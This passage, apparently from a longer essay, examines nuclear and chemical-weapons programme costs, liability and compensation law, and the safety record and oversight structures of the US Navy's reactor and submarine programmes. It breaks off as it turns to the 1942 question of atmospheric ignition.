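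| Accepted chance of going over budget | Amount to add | Swiss budget (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 67% | 13.7 |
| 20% | 202% | 24.9 |
| 10% | 281% | 31.4 |
| 5% | 427% | 43.4 |

The plant operators' cost study had allowed 23.2 per cent for contingencies, which would have been enough for only 28 per cent of the past projects. Such estimates determine how much the operators pay into state-controlled funds. But the true cost will be known only decades after the last plant closes. By then the present owners will probably no longer exist in their current form, and Swiss law leaves the public to cover any shortfall.

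The expected overrun depends heavily on which projects count as similar. A deep waste store is also a kind of mine, and the 20 deep mines that Budzier and colleagues examined had a median overrun of zero. They excluded the mines because their overruns differed significantly from those of nuclear projects. That is a reasonable test, but the comparison included only 11 stores for the most radioactive waste, with a median overrun of 40 per cent. Their client, the Swiss Energy Foundation, had already called for a 100 per cent surcharge. Their figures could also be too low for Switzerland, because they measured overruns from the decision to build. Switzerland did not expect to take that decision until 2031, so its earlier estimate had more time to grow. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues also treat the method's validity and limits as open questions in *Reference class forecasting*.

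### Destroying the chemical weapons

Even this method would have left the first budget for destroying America's chemical weapons far too low. In 1985 the Army expected to spend about $1.7 billion and finish by 1994. Adding 427 per cent, the largest correction in the table above, gives about $9 billion. The work took until July 2023 and cost about $40 billion.

GAO recorded the main revisions in *Chemical Munitions* (1985), *Chemical Weapons* (1991), *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1995) and a second report called *Chemical Weapons* (2003).

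| Year | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | Expected in 1994 |
| 1988 | $3.1 billion | Expected in April 1997 |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | Expected in July 1999 |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | Expected in 2004 |
| 2001 | $24 billion | Postponed again |
| 2023 | $40–42 billion | Finished in July |

The final cost is uncertain. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) quotes an estimate of around $40 billion from John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, a disarmament group. *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023), a New York Times article carried by The Salt Lake Tribune, gives close to $42 billion. The figures in the table span almost forty years of inflation and do not all cover the same work, so the real increase was smaller than 24-fold, though still very large.

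At first, costs rose for ordinary reasons. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990) reports that the Army blamed stricter environmental rules, budget cuts and delays at its plants. A year later, GAO added rising wages, more expensive materials and technical problems. By 1995 the Army had spent about $2 billion and destroyed 2 per cent of the stockpile.

The larger cause was that the Army had based its cost estimate on a method that many of its neighbours would not accept. It had once disposed of old chemical munitions by sinking them aboard obsolete ships. After public anger ended that practice, it planned to burn the stockpile in incinerators. In 1984 Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker in Kentucky, learned that the Army meant to burn nerve agent five miles from his house. He and others said that officials would not tell them what would come out of the chimney. Campaigners eventually blocked incinerators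 in four states, and Congress ordered the Defense Department to find other methods.

The last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, used neutralisation instead. Robots opened and drained each shell, and workers broke down the agent with hot water and caustic soda. In Colorado, bacteria then digested what remained of the mustard agent. The Kentucky plant was supposed to treat its liquid waste with very hot, pressurised water, but that process proved less safe than its designers had hoped, and the plant sent the waste elsewhere for incineration.

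Officials described the cost of this change in the Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable on the Successful Destruction*. The Army had destroyed nearly 90 per cent of the stockpile by January 2012, mostly by burning it. Destroying the last 10 per cent cost a little over $13.5 billion, and closing the two plants that did it would cost another $2 billion to $3 billion. If the total was about $40 billion, each percentage point of the stockpile cost more than four times as much to destroy at these two sites as at the others, without adjusting for inflation.

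Whether the extra money was well spent depends partly on how dangerous the incinerators were. The programme's head, Michael Abaie, said the Army had used them safely at its other sites, which suggests that the money added little safety. But it did help win the consent of people who had no reason to trust the Army, and without that consent the last plants might never have opened. An estimate made in 1985 could have budgeted for winning consent, for example by including the cost of a second method in case the first proved politically unworkable.

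### The nuclear arsenal and its clean-up

The US government never added up what it spent on nuclear weapons. Stephen Schwartz and a team at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, did so over four years and published the result as *Atomic Audit* (1998). They counted $5,481 billion from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. The future cost of clean-up and dismantling brings the total to $5,821 billion, according to Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* (1998).

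Developing, testing and building the bombs and warheads accounted for only 7 per cent of that larger total, or $409 billion. The aircraft, missiles, submarines and other means of delivering them accounted for 56 per cent, defences against nuclear attack for 16 per cent, and command, communications and intelligence for 14 per cent.

Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, calls the total "a floor rather than a ceiling". The largest unknown is how much of the cost of the ordinary armed forces to include, since many of their ships, guns and aircraft could also fire nuclear weapons. His team counted 15 per cent, or $1.2 trillion. Counting 20 per cent would add $400 billion.

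The Army, Navy and Air Force also had an incentive to order more warheads because the AEC paid for them. To the services they were "free goods", so an officer choosing between a nuclear and a conventional warhead had little financial reason to prefer the conventional one. Former officials told Schwartz and others that the stockpile would have been much smaller if the services had paid for it themselves.

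Clean-up was easy to ignore for a similar reason. During the war, engineers at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which left a highly radioactive liquid. They stored it in underground tanks made of carbon steel because stainless steel was scarce. The acid would have eaten through the tanks, so they added lye and water, which greatly increased the amount of waste. They meant the tanks to be temporary, but after the war nobody came back to the problem, and millions of gallons leaked into the ground.

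The Treasury Department's annual estimate of what the government still has to spend on environmental cleanup and disposal, *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026), puts the total at $667.3 billion on 30 September 2025. The Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons plants, owes $538.6 billion of it and the Defense Department owes $108.0 billion. Not all of this comes from nuclear weapons, since the Energy Department's share includes sites that did civilian nuclear research and the Defense Department's includes ordinary bases.

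The federal total was $212 billion in 1997, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, which explains a little under half of the increase. The rest is harder to excuse, because almost three decades of clean-up should have reduced the remaining bill. The Energy Department's clean-up office expects to be working until as late as 2122. Its budget is about $8.5 billion a year, and at that rate its remaining half a trillion dollars of work would take about sixty years, even if the estimate never rose again.

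The bill may well rise, because the Treasury figure leaves out the cost of cleaning up sites where no feasible method yet exists and some of the monitoring that will continue after 2100. It also includes nothing for buried chemical munitions, because the Defense Department does not know how many there are. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) reports that the independent auditor KPMG could not find enough evidence to support parts of the estimates for Hanford and three other sites or offices. The bill could also fall. GAO lists a possible saving of up to $210 billion from setting more of Hanford's less radioactive waste in grout, a cement-like mixture.

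### The dispute over General Electric's indemnity

A government can postpone clean-up, but a contractor wants to know who will pay for an accident before it handles any fuel. General Electric began work on the aircraft reactor in June 1951 under a preliminary contract that did not settle this. The company wanted the government to cover accident costs without limit, because an aircraft carrying a reactor could crash on a town.

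The AEC's negotiators replied that the contract did not include flight tests, that ground tests were no more dangerous than other AEC work, and that an accident in an inhabited area was extremely unlikely. This did not answer the company's worry, because a single accident might ruin General Electric without an unlimited promise from the government. If an accident was so unlikely, that promise would probably cost the government nothing.

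By December 1952 General Electric had trained its staff for critical experiments, in which engineers assemble just enough fuel to sustain a chain reaction. It then refused to accept the uranium. In September 1953 the AEC offered an indemnity that depended on Congress providing the money. General Electric agreed to begin testing fuel in an existing government reactor, but still would not take enough uranium for the critical experiments.

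An unlimited promise needed the President's approval, which the AEC requested in February 1954. The Attorney General wanted an exception for bad faith and wilful misconduct, so that the government would not have to pay for the company's deliberate wrongdoing. Eisenhower approved the revised version in July, and the experiments went ahead about 18 months late.

The AEC later said the delay was unavoidable because General Electric had at first demanded cover for non-nuclear risks too. GAO replied that three years was too long to settle such a question, but said only that the dispute "may have" delayed reactor development. That caution seems right, because the government also cut back the whole aircraft programme in the spring of 1953, and General Electric might have lost some of those months anyway.

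### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Companies that wanted to build civilian reactors had the same worry, and Congress addressed it for the whole industry in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Each power company had to buy as much private insurance as it could get, which was then about $60 million. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the act capped the company's liability at $560 million.

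For large reactors, other power companies have since taken over the government's layer. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the present system. If an accident harms the public, private insurance on that plant pays the first $500 million. After that, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the remaining damage, up to about $158 million each, or $15.0 billion across all 95 reactors. A possible 5 per cent surcharge brings the limit on the industry's liability, counting both layers, to about $16.3 billion.

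Victims might wait years for the full amount, because plant owners have to pay no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress must decide whether to pay the rest and where to find the money. In return for the cap, plant owners accept all liability for damage to the public, including damage that a supplier caused. After a severe release, they also give up most of their legal defences. People who are harmed therefore do not have to prove which company was careless.

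The government still promises its own money in two cases. For reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical output, it covers the gap between the required insurance, which may be $74 million or less, and the old limit of $560 million. For companies that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, it covers all their liability, up to a cap of $16.6 billion. These contractors will never have to pay for an accident, but they are still under some pressure because the department can fine them for breaking safety rules and their staff can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations.

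Critics call the Price-Anderson Act a subsidy because it caps a power company's liability for the worst accidents, so the company pays less for insurance than its risk would justify. This makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Owners also have less to lose from a disaster, and so less reason to spend money on preventing one. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The cap for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion.

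Supporters reply that private insurers would not cover these rare, enormous losses at any useful price. The most cover that companies can buy is the $500 million in the first layer, about 3 per cent of the total cap. Supporters also argue that without the Act, a bankrupt utility would leave victims with little, whereas the present system pays quickly and costs taxpayers almost nothing. The Department of Energy (2023) defended the indemnity it gives its contractors by writing that it had no "equivalent and adequate alternative".

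The reply explains why the government might have to step in, but it does not show that there is no subsidy. Whoever agrees to bear a loss for free gives away something valuable, even if its value is hard to measure because nobody will sell insurance against that loss. The shared second layer partly answers the complaint about incentives, because each owner stands to lose about $158 million from an accident at another owner's plant and so has reason to care how its competitors behave.

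No American accident has ever used up the first layer. The largest payout, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. This record cannot settle the argument because it is good evidence about moderate accidents but provides very little evidence about the rare ones that the cap exists for.

### Compensating people exposed to nuclear tests

The Price-Anderson Act covers accidents, but people who fell ill after the government's deliberate nuclear tests had no comparable protection. The United States carried out nearly 200 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1962. People who had lived downwind and men who had mined the uranium later sued the government for failing to warn them, but appeal courts dismissed their cases. In 1990 Congress responded with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* describes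 as "partial restitution".

The Act makes one-time payments to people who were in a listed place or job at a listed time and later developed a listed disease. They do not have to prove that radiation caused it, which is sensible because cancer is common and doctors usually cannot tell which cases came from fallout. But eligibility therefore depends on the lists. The original Act paid $50,000 to "downwinders" in parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona and $75,000 to people who took part in the tests. It left out New Mexico's downwinders, although the first test took place there.

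The programme lapsed in June 2024, and Congress revived and widened it in July 2025. Downwinders and test participants now receive $100,000 each, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025). Eighty years after that first test, people with a qualifying disease who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between 1944 and 1962 can claim for the first time.

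The new law also covers people who lived near waste from the wartime bomb project in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Legis1, a congressional news service, reports that they receive $50,000 or the amount of their medical bills, whichever is greater, and that their survivors receive $25,000. Uranium workers receive $100,000, and the new law moves the last qualifying year of work from 1971 to 1990.

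Claims arrived much faster than officials could handle them. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026) shows that by 28 August 2026 the government had received 51,709 claims under the new law, approved 9,750 and refused 46, leaving 41,913 waiting. So few refusals suggest that people who fit the lists can prove it with little trouble, and that their main difficulty is the queue. EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026) reports that by 17 November claims had passed 67,000 and approvals 14,000. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 17 November that awards to newly eligible people had reached $1 billion.

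Since 1990 the Act has awarded more than $3.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). That is less than 0.1 per cent of what *Atomic Audit* found the government had spent on nuclear weapons. New claims can be filed until 31 December 2027. A House bill of August 2026 would extend the programme by 15 years and raise the largest payment to $150,000, as Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026) reports.

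## One technical authority: the US Navy's reactors

Insurance and compensation help people only after an accident. To prevent one, somebody needs the technical authority to refuse an unsafe design and enough freedom from the schedule to use that authority. The US Navy gave this authority to the head of its reactor programme, who also had to deliver the reactors. The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident, even though this arrangement looks like a smaller version of the AEC's conflict of interest.

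### How Rickover ran both offices

In August 1948 the Navy put Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineer who had studied reactors at Oak Ridge, in charge of a new nuclear power branch. By 1949 he also headed the office for naval reactors at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). He needed both posts because the Navy designed and operated ships while the AEC controlled reactor research. He could send the AEC a request as a naval officer and then approve it as an AEC official. The joint organisation became known as Naval Reactors, and he ran it for 33 years.

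Bowman (2003), Rickover's third successor, described the job to Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*. The director is responsible for research, design, purchasing, construction, testing, operating procedures, refuelling and disposal, and for choosing and training the crews. Bowman had a headquarters staff of about 380, and some 50 people reported directly to him. His section heads had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme. An engineer who designed a component might still be responsible for it years later, when it was at sea, and so had good reason to avoid short cuts.

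Staff put every recommendation in writing and needed the agreement of each section with a stake in it. In July 1949 Rickover began reading these papers before they went out, and his successors continued to do so. When engineers disagreed, they put both cases to Bowman, who either decided or asked for more data. He first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then chose among them on cost and schedule. If he needed more money or time, he asked for it.

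Rickover also built a full-size reactor plant on land before he sent one to sea. The first, S1W, ran in the Idaho desert inside a section of submarine hull, with a tank of water around it to imitate the ocean. He insisted that the machinery fit a real hull so that his engineers could not put off working out how to fit everything in. In June 1953 they ran the plant for about four days, long enough to have carried a submarine across the Atlantic. USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea in January 1955.

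The Navy also uses land-based reactors and moored ships for training. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), students spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning to operate a working reactor, then qualify again on their own ship. Rickover personally interviewed every officer who applied. Houston (2026) told the Senate in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that the present director still interviews hundreds of candidates a year.

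The director learns of defects in several ways. The captain of each nuclear ship reports to him on its propulsion plant. Each shipyard has a resident representative who answers to him and not to the yard's managers. At least one of the representative's assistants does nothing but audit radiation controls (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, 2026). A yard that has fallen behind schedule would therefore find it hard to hide a problem.

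The AEC promoted civilian reactors that companies would own and run, so it could approve a weak design and leave the companies to deal with the problems. Rickover had to keep his reactors working at sea for decades. This gave him strong reasons to take safety seriously, although he still faced a conflict between delivery and safety.

### From a personal arrangement to law

At first the arrangement depended on an agreement between two agencies and on Rickover's supporters in Congress. Navy selection boards twice passed him over for promotion, and he would have had to retire if senators had not intervened in 1953. The Reagan administration retired him in January 1982, when he was 82.

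On 1 February 1982 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the post. The order requires the same person to head the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy (Reagan Library, 1982). The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The term is eight years, which is longer than most cabinet members or admirals stay in one job, and the departments can shorten it only if both agree.

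A later president could have revoked the order, so in October 1984 Congress provided that it would stay in force "until changed by law" (GovInfo). Another law assigns the same powers to a deputy administrator of the agency that now runs the nuclear weapons complex (OpenJurist, *50 USC 2406*). In December 2025 Congress re-enacted the 1984 wording, this time among the laws on the armed forces (Counsel Stack, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

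### What 7,600 reactor-years can prove

The latest official count is more than 7,600 reactor-years as of December 2024, when the Navy had 97 reactors. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Officials often quote distance instead, which the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) puts at more than 179 million miles. Reactor-years are the better measure because a reactor can also fail in harbour.

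If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). The 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance is 5 per cent. Solving e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/N. For 7,600 reactor-years, that is roughly one accident in every 2,500 reactor-years. A fleet of 97 reactors with that rate would have an accident about every 26 years.

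| True accident rate, per reactor-year | Average gap between accidents in a fleet of 97 | Chance of no accident in 7,600 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 years | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 26 years | 5% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 41 years | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 103 years | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,031 years | 93% |

The record is strong evidence against an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 reactor-years, but we can hardly use it to tell a good programme from a superb one. The upper bound on the rate falls slowly as experience accumulates. NASA (2003), in a study of the Navy's methods, counted 5,400 reactor-years, which gives a bound of 1 in 1,800. Another two decades without an accident lowered it only to 1 in 2,500. The present fleet would have to run for about 230 more years without an accident to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

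The Navy's reactors may well be safer than civilian ones, but their clean record alone also does not prove it. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years. If naval reactors were exactly as dangerous, they would still have had a 15 per cent chance of reaching 7,600 reactor-years without an accident.

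The calculation also assumes the rate stays the same. By 2003 the programme had developed 27 plant designs, and a hidden flaw in one of them could affect every ship of a class at once. The calculation does not measure how bad an accident would be or how well the reactors would survive a war. It also depends on the Navy's own judgement of what counts as a reactor accident.

Radiation doses are better evidence of good management because the Navy can measure them every year. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford report that the total dose to crews and shipyard workers in 2025 was about 2 per cent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now runs 17 per cent more nuclear ships. Nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The programme adopted its limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, 27 years before that limit became binding on civilian plants. In 2002 the Defense Nuclear Facilities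 Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites, called Naval Reactors "a model program" and noted that its people received much lower doses than the department's staff as a whole.

### The loss of USS *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction.

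*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last refit, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new technique at the time, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. One or more joints probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air apparently froze and blocked the pipes.

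Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustic analyst, has argued from underwater recordings that the electrical failure came first and that the hull flooded only when it collapsed. On either account, the crew lost the reactor's power when they most needed it. Rickover later changed the operating procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster and keep drawing steam in an emergency. The Navy does not count *Thresher* as a reactor accident because the reactor did not fail. That definition is reasonable if the concern is radiation, but a record of "no reactor accidents" does not rule out deaths to which a reactor shutdown contributed.

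### SUBSAFE: certifying the rest of the submarine

The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking, and issued the certification rules that December. SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping water out of the submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other offices handle fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark on drawings every structure, system and component that matters for SUBSAFE's purpose, and the strict rules apply only to those items.

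Certification covers design, materials, fabrication and testing, and it requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. This means records made at the time of the work, such as weld forms and pressure-test results, signed by the person who did it. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the part, however good the workmanship. It keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Workers who later open a certified system must document what they did and prove that they restored it.

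Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, auditors examine a sample of its records and inspect some of the installed equipment. They also visit each organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including the Navy's own headquarters, to see whether its methods can produce a submarine that qualifies for certification.

The Navy divides the final decision among three offices. A programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance. A separate technical authority sets the requirements, and only it can approve an exception. A safety and quality office runs the audits. The programme manager presents the evidence to the other two, and any of the three can halt the certification until the problem is resolved.

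This is almost the reverse of Naval Reactors, where one director decides everything and safety is part of every engineer's job. But both systems give a technical expert the power to refuse, and neither lets a manager who is short of time overrule that expert. The Navy's experience therefore does not show that a hazardous programme needs a single head.

Sullivan reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and that it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified one. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of those losses happened before 1946, in much cruder submarines. Of the three between 1946 and 1963, one followed a battery explosion and another a collision, so only the loss of *Thresher* is a clear example of what SUBSAFE was meant to prevent. Better evidence came in 2005, when USS *San Francisco* struck an undersea mountain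 at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew brought the badly damaged submarine to the surface.

After reviews in the mid-1980s, senior engineers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" in the programme, with staff starting to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy responded with an independent audit office and stricter discipline. Staff now attend annual training, where they hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Scholars disagree about whether any organisation can stay highly reliable for long, and both sides can cite this episode.

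### What the loss of USS *Scorpion* adds

USS *Scorpion* sank south-west of the Azores on 22 May 1968 with 99 men aboard. SUBSAFE had begun five years earlier, but the Navy had not certified the submarine under it. To get *Scorpion* back to sea sooner, the Navy had put off some of the submarine's safety work, including a new emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks, and had restricted how deep it could dive.

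Sullivan argues that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of *Scorpion*. That is hard to assess because investigators still disagree about the cause, with suggestions including a faulty torpedo and a battery explosion. The loss does show that the Navy was prepared to send out an uncertified submarine when it was short of ships, and that a perfect record for certified submarines leaves out the riskiest part of the fleet. It is not evidence that certification fails, because *Scorpion* had not been certified.

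The Navy has sampled the seabed around both wrecks several times. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports no sign that fuel has escaped from either reactor. The sediment contained a little radioactive cobalt from the cooling systems, at less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. *Scorpion* also carried two torpedoes with nuclear warheads, and the plutonium nearby matched fallout from weapons tests. These results support the claim that the fuel resists seawater, but the last reported samples date from 1998.

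### Reactor accidents in the US Army and the Soviet Navy

The US Army developed small reactors in the same period, without anyone in Rickover's position. SL-1 was a prototype in Idaho for reactors that would heat and power remote Arctic radar stations. On 3 January 1961 three servicemen were reconnecting its control rods after a shutdown. The job required them to lift the central rod about four inches by hand, but one of them raised it about twenty. The reactor, designed for 3 megawatts, went prompt critical and reached nearly 20,000 within a few thousandths of a second. The water around the core flashed into steam and threw the reactor vessel about nine feet upwards. All three men died, and investigators never learned why the rod had come out so far.

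The mistake was fatal because SL-1 was badly designed and could go critical when a single rod was moved. The operators also knew that the rods sometimes stuck and that strips of neutron-absorbing boron in the core were deteriorating. An AEC laboratory had designed the reactor, a private company ran it for the AEC, and the Army supplied the crew. Because responsibility was split among them, no single person had to decide whether a reactor in that condition should keep running. After the accident, American designers adopted the standard rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most powerful control rod fully withdrawn.

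The Soviet Navy had several fatal reactor accidents. In July 1961 a cooling pipe failed on the submarine K-19, which had no backup cooling system. Crew members built one inside the reactor compartment, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. In May 1968 part of the core overheated on K-27, an experimental submarine cooled by liquid metal, and at least nine men died. In August 1985 shipyard workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted the reactor's lid with the control rods still attached. The reactor went prompt critical, much as SL-1 had 24 years earlier, and the explosion killed ten people.

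The Soviet Union built about 250 nuclear submarines, most of them with two reactors. If those reactors ran for roughly as many years in total as the American ones, an American fleet with the accident rate implied by the three Soviet accidents would also have had three on average. Its chance of having none would have been roughly e^(−3), or 5 per cent. There were other serious Soviet accidents too, which makes luck an even less likely explanation for the difference.

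Central control improves safety only if the person in charge is willing to delay a ship. Soviet control was at least as centralised as Rickover's, but the Soviet leadership wanted to catch up with the American fleet quickly, and K-19's builders sent it to sea without equipment that its crew soon needed.

### Why the nuclear aircraft did not succeed the same way

From 1952 one officer also headed both the AEC and Air Force offices for the nuclear aircraft, so the dual post cannot explain why the submarine succeeded and the aircraft failed. Nor can divided contracts, because GAO criticised both programmes on similar grounds. It faulted the AEC and the Air Force for signing separate contracts with the same engine builders, and had reached similar conclusions in January 1962 about Rickover's land-based prototype for a large surface ship.

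The biggest difference from the Air Force's project was that the Navy could use a mediocre reactor. A diesel submarine could run fully submerged at useful speeds for only hours before recharging its batteries. Almost any reactor that fitted inside the hull would be a large improvement, and the first submarine core lasted for about 62,000 miles. The Air Force already had bombers that flew fast and far, so a nuclear bomber had to match them before its endurance was useful.

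The submarine's reactor also had to meet easier technical requirements than an aircraft's. The water in a pressurised-water reactor has to stay below 705°F (374°C), because above that temperature it cannot remain liquid at any pressure. Even General Electric's less ambitious aircraft engine had to heat air to about 1,500°F. A submarine could also carry the weight of its reactor's shield.

These advantages made the Navy's requirement easy to keep stable. Like the aircraft's managers, Rickover hedged by developing two kinds of reactor. *Nautilus* used pressurised water, and USS *Seawolf*, which went to sea in 1957, used liquid metal. But he could compare them in service and soon chose water for every later ship, whereas the aircraft's managers never flew either of their engines and never chose between them.

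Rickover's control of money and people also mattered. He won funds from both agencies and built his own support in Congress, while the aircraft's managers had to wait for the Air Force and the Defense Department to agree on what they wanted. He also stayed long enough to see his decisions tested. His personality probably helped the submarine arrive early and his methods probably helped keep it safe, but neither would have produced an alloy that could survive inside the aircraft's engine.

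### What NASA learned from the Navy

NASA began studying the Navy's submarine programmes in August 2002, six months before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing its crew of seven. In its 2003 report on Naval Reactors, NASA praised the programme's stable contractors, conservative requirements and easy access to the director. NASA's team was also struck that managers were supposed to look for objections to a proposal if nobody raised any.

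The team noted that Naval Reactors did not need a separate safety office because safety was so much a part of its ordinary engineering. Bowman did keep a small group of safety analysts, partly to check that his staff were not getting used to danger. For NASA, however, the team suggested stronger independent safety organisations with a larger role in critical decisions, an arrangement closer to SUBSAFE. This was sensible advice because NASA's managers had not yet made safety part of their daily work.

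The official inquiry reached a similar view. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. It also recommended giving NASA's safety staff their own funding and a line of command outside the shuttle programme. The board had found a "silent safety" system, weakened by budget cuts, whose staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation, but the board concluded that the agency did not work that way in practice.

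The board's praise for the Navy was not entirely independent. Its executive secretary, Theron Bradley, had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and several other veterans of the programme served on the board's support staff, according to NR-HA's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*. These ties help explain why the board looked to the Navy for a model, though they do not make its recommendations wrong.

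Rickover doubted that others could borrow his methods piece by piece. After the Three Mile Island accident, he told Congress that each part of his programme depended on all the others: "Trying to select one aspect as the key one will not work." NASA was in a harder position than the Navy because it flew only a few complicated vehicles and could not build up thousands of years of operating experience.

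### Criticisms of the Navy's model

A system with one powerful head depends on choosing the right person. Rickover kept his post until he was 82, and few people in the Navy could overrule him. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting more than $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built his submarines. The programme did not depend on him alone, since it has survived his departure and probably more than half of its reactor-years have come since then. But the director's eight-year term would protect even a poor director from political pressure.

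Outsiders have limited means of checking the programme. The Navy keeps its reactor designs secret, and the NRC reviews them but does not license them. Other agencies have confirmed some of the programme's results. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed harbours, and federal health researchers reported in 1983 that one shipyard's dose records were reliable.

The Navy's figures on injury claims are less reassuring. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford list 1,902 claims for radiation injury over the programme's history, of which 73 succeeded. The Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. Since 2023 the programme has left new veterans' claims out of its main table because it disagrees with how the Department of Veterans Affairs decides them, though it discloses the figures in a footnote. In 2025 alone veterans filed 1,640 claims and won 128. The Navy has a fair scientific point, because 89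 per cent of the lifetime doses were below 1 rem, and a dose of 1 rem would raise a person's risk of dying of cancer by only about 0.04 percentage points. But an organisation that judges its own safety should not drop results from its main table because it thinks another agency got them wrong.

The model is also expensive. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $2.39 billion for one year, excluding what the Navy spends on the ships themselves. Houston estimates the programme's environmental liabilities at about $7 billion. The expense is easier to justify for submarines, where nuclear propulsion provides something no other engine can, than for surface ships. The Navy retired its nuclear cruisers in the 1990s because they cost more to run than similar conventional ships and the Cold War had ended. TWZ's *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships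 Will Reverse One Of The Navy's Largest Mistakes* covers the latest attempt to bring nuclear power back to large surface warships. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, defends the attempt on the grounds of range.

Rickover's preference for pressurised water may have had drawbacks outside the Navy too. He directed the construction of Shippingport, America's first large civilian nuclear power station, and used the same kind of reactor there. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this early lead helped water-cooled reactors dominate the civilian market before anyone had properly tested the alternatives. Within the Navy, the preference is easier to defend. After the accident on K-27, the Soviet Union built only a few more submarines with reactors cooled by liquid metal. They were very fast, but their coolant could freeze if the crew let the reactor get too cold.

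## Bounding an unknown catastrophe before the first test

The Navy can judge its reactors by thousands of reactor-years of experience. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had no such record when they asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Because ignition would have killed everyone, they had to settle the question by calculation before the first test.

### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley, California, to study the theory of the bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a larger weapon that would use the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He asked whether that heat might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction might spread around the world. The hydrogen in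 the oceans raised a similar worry.

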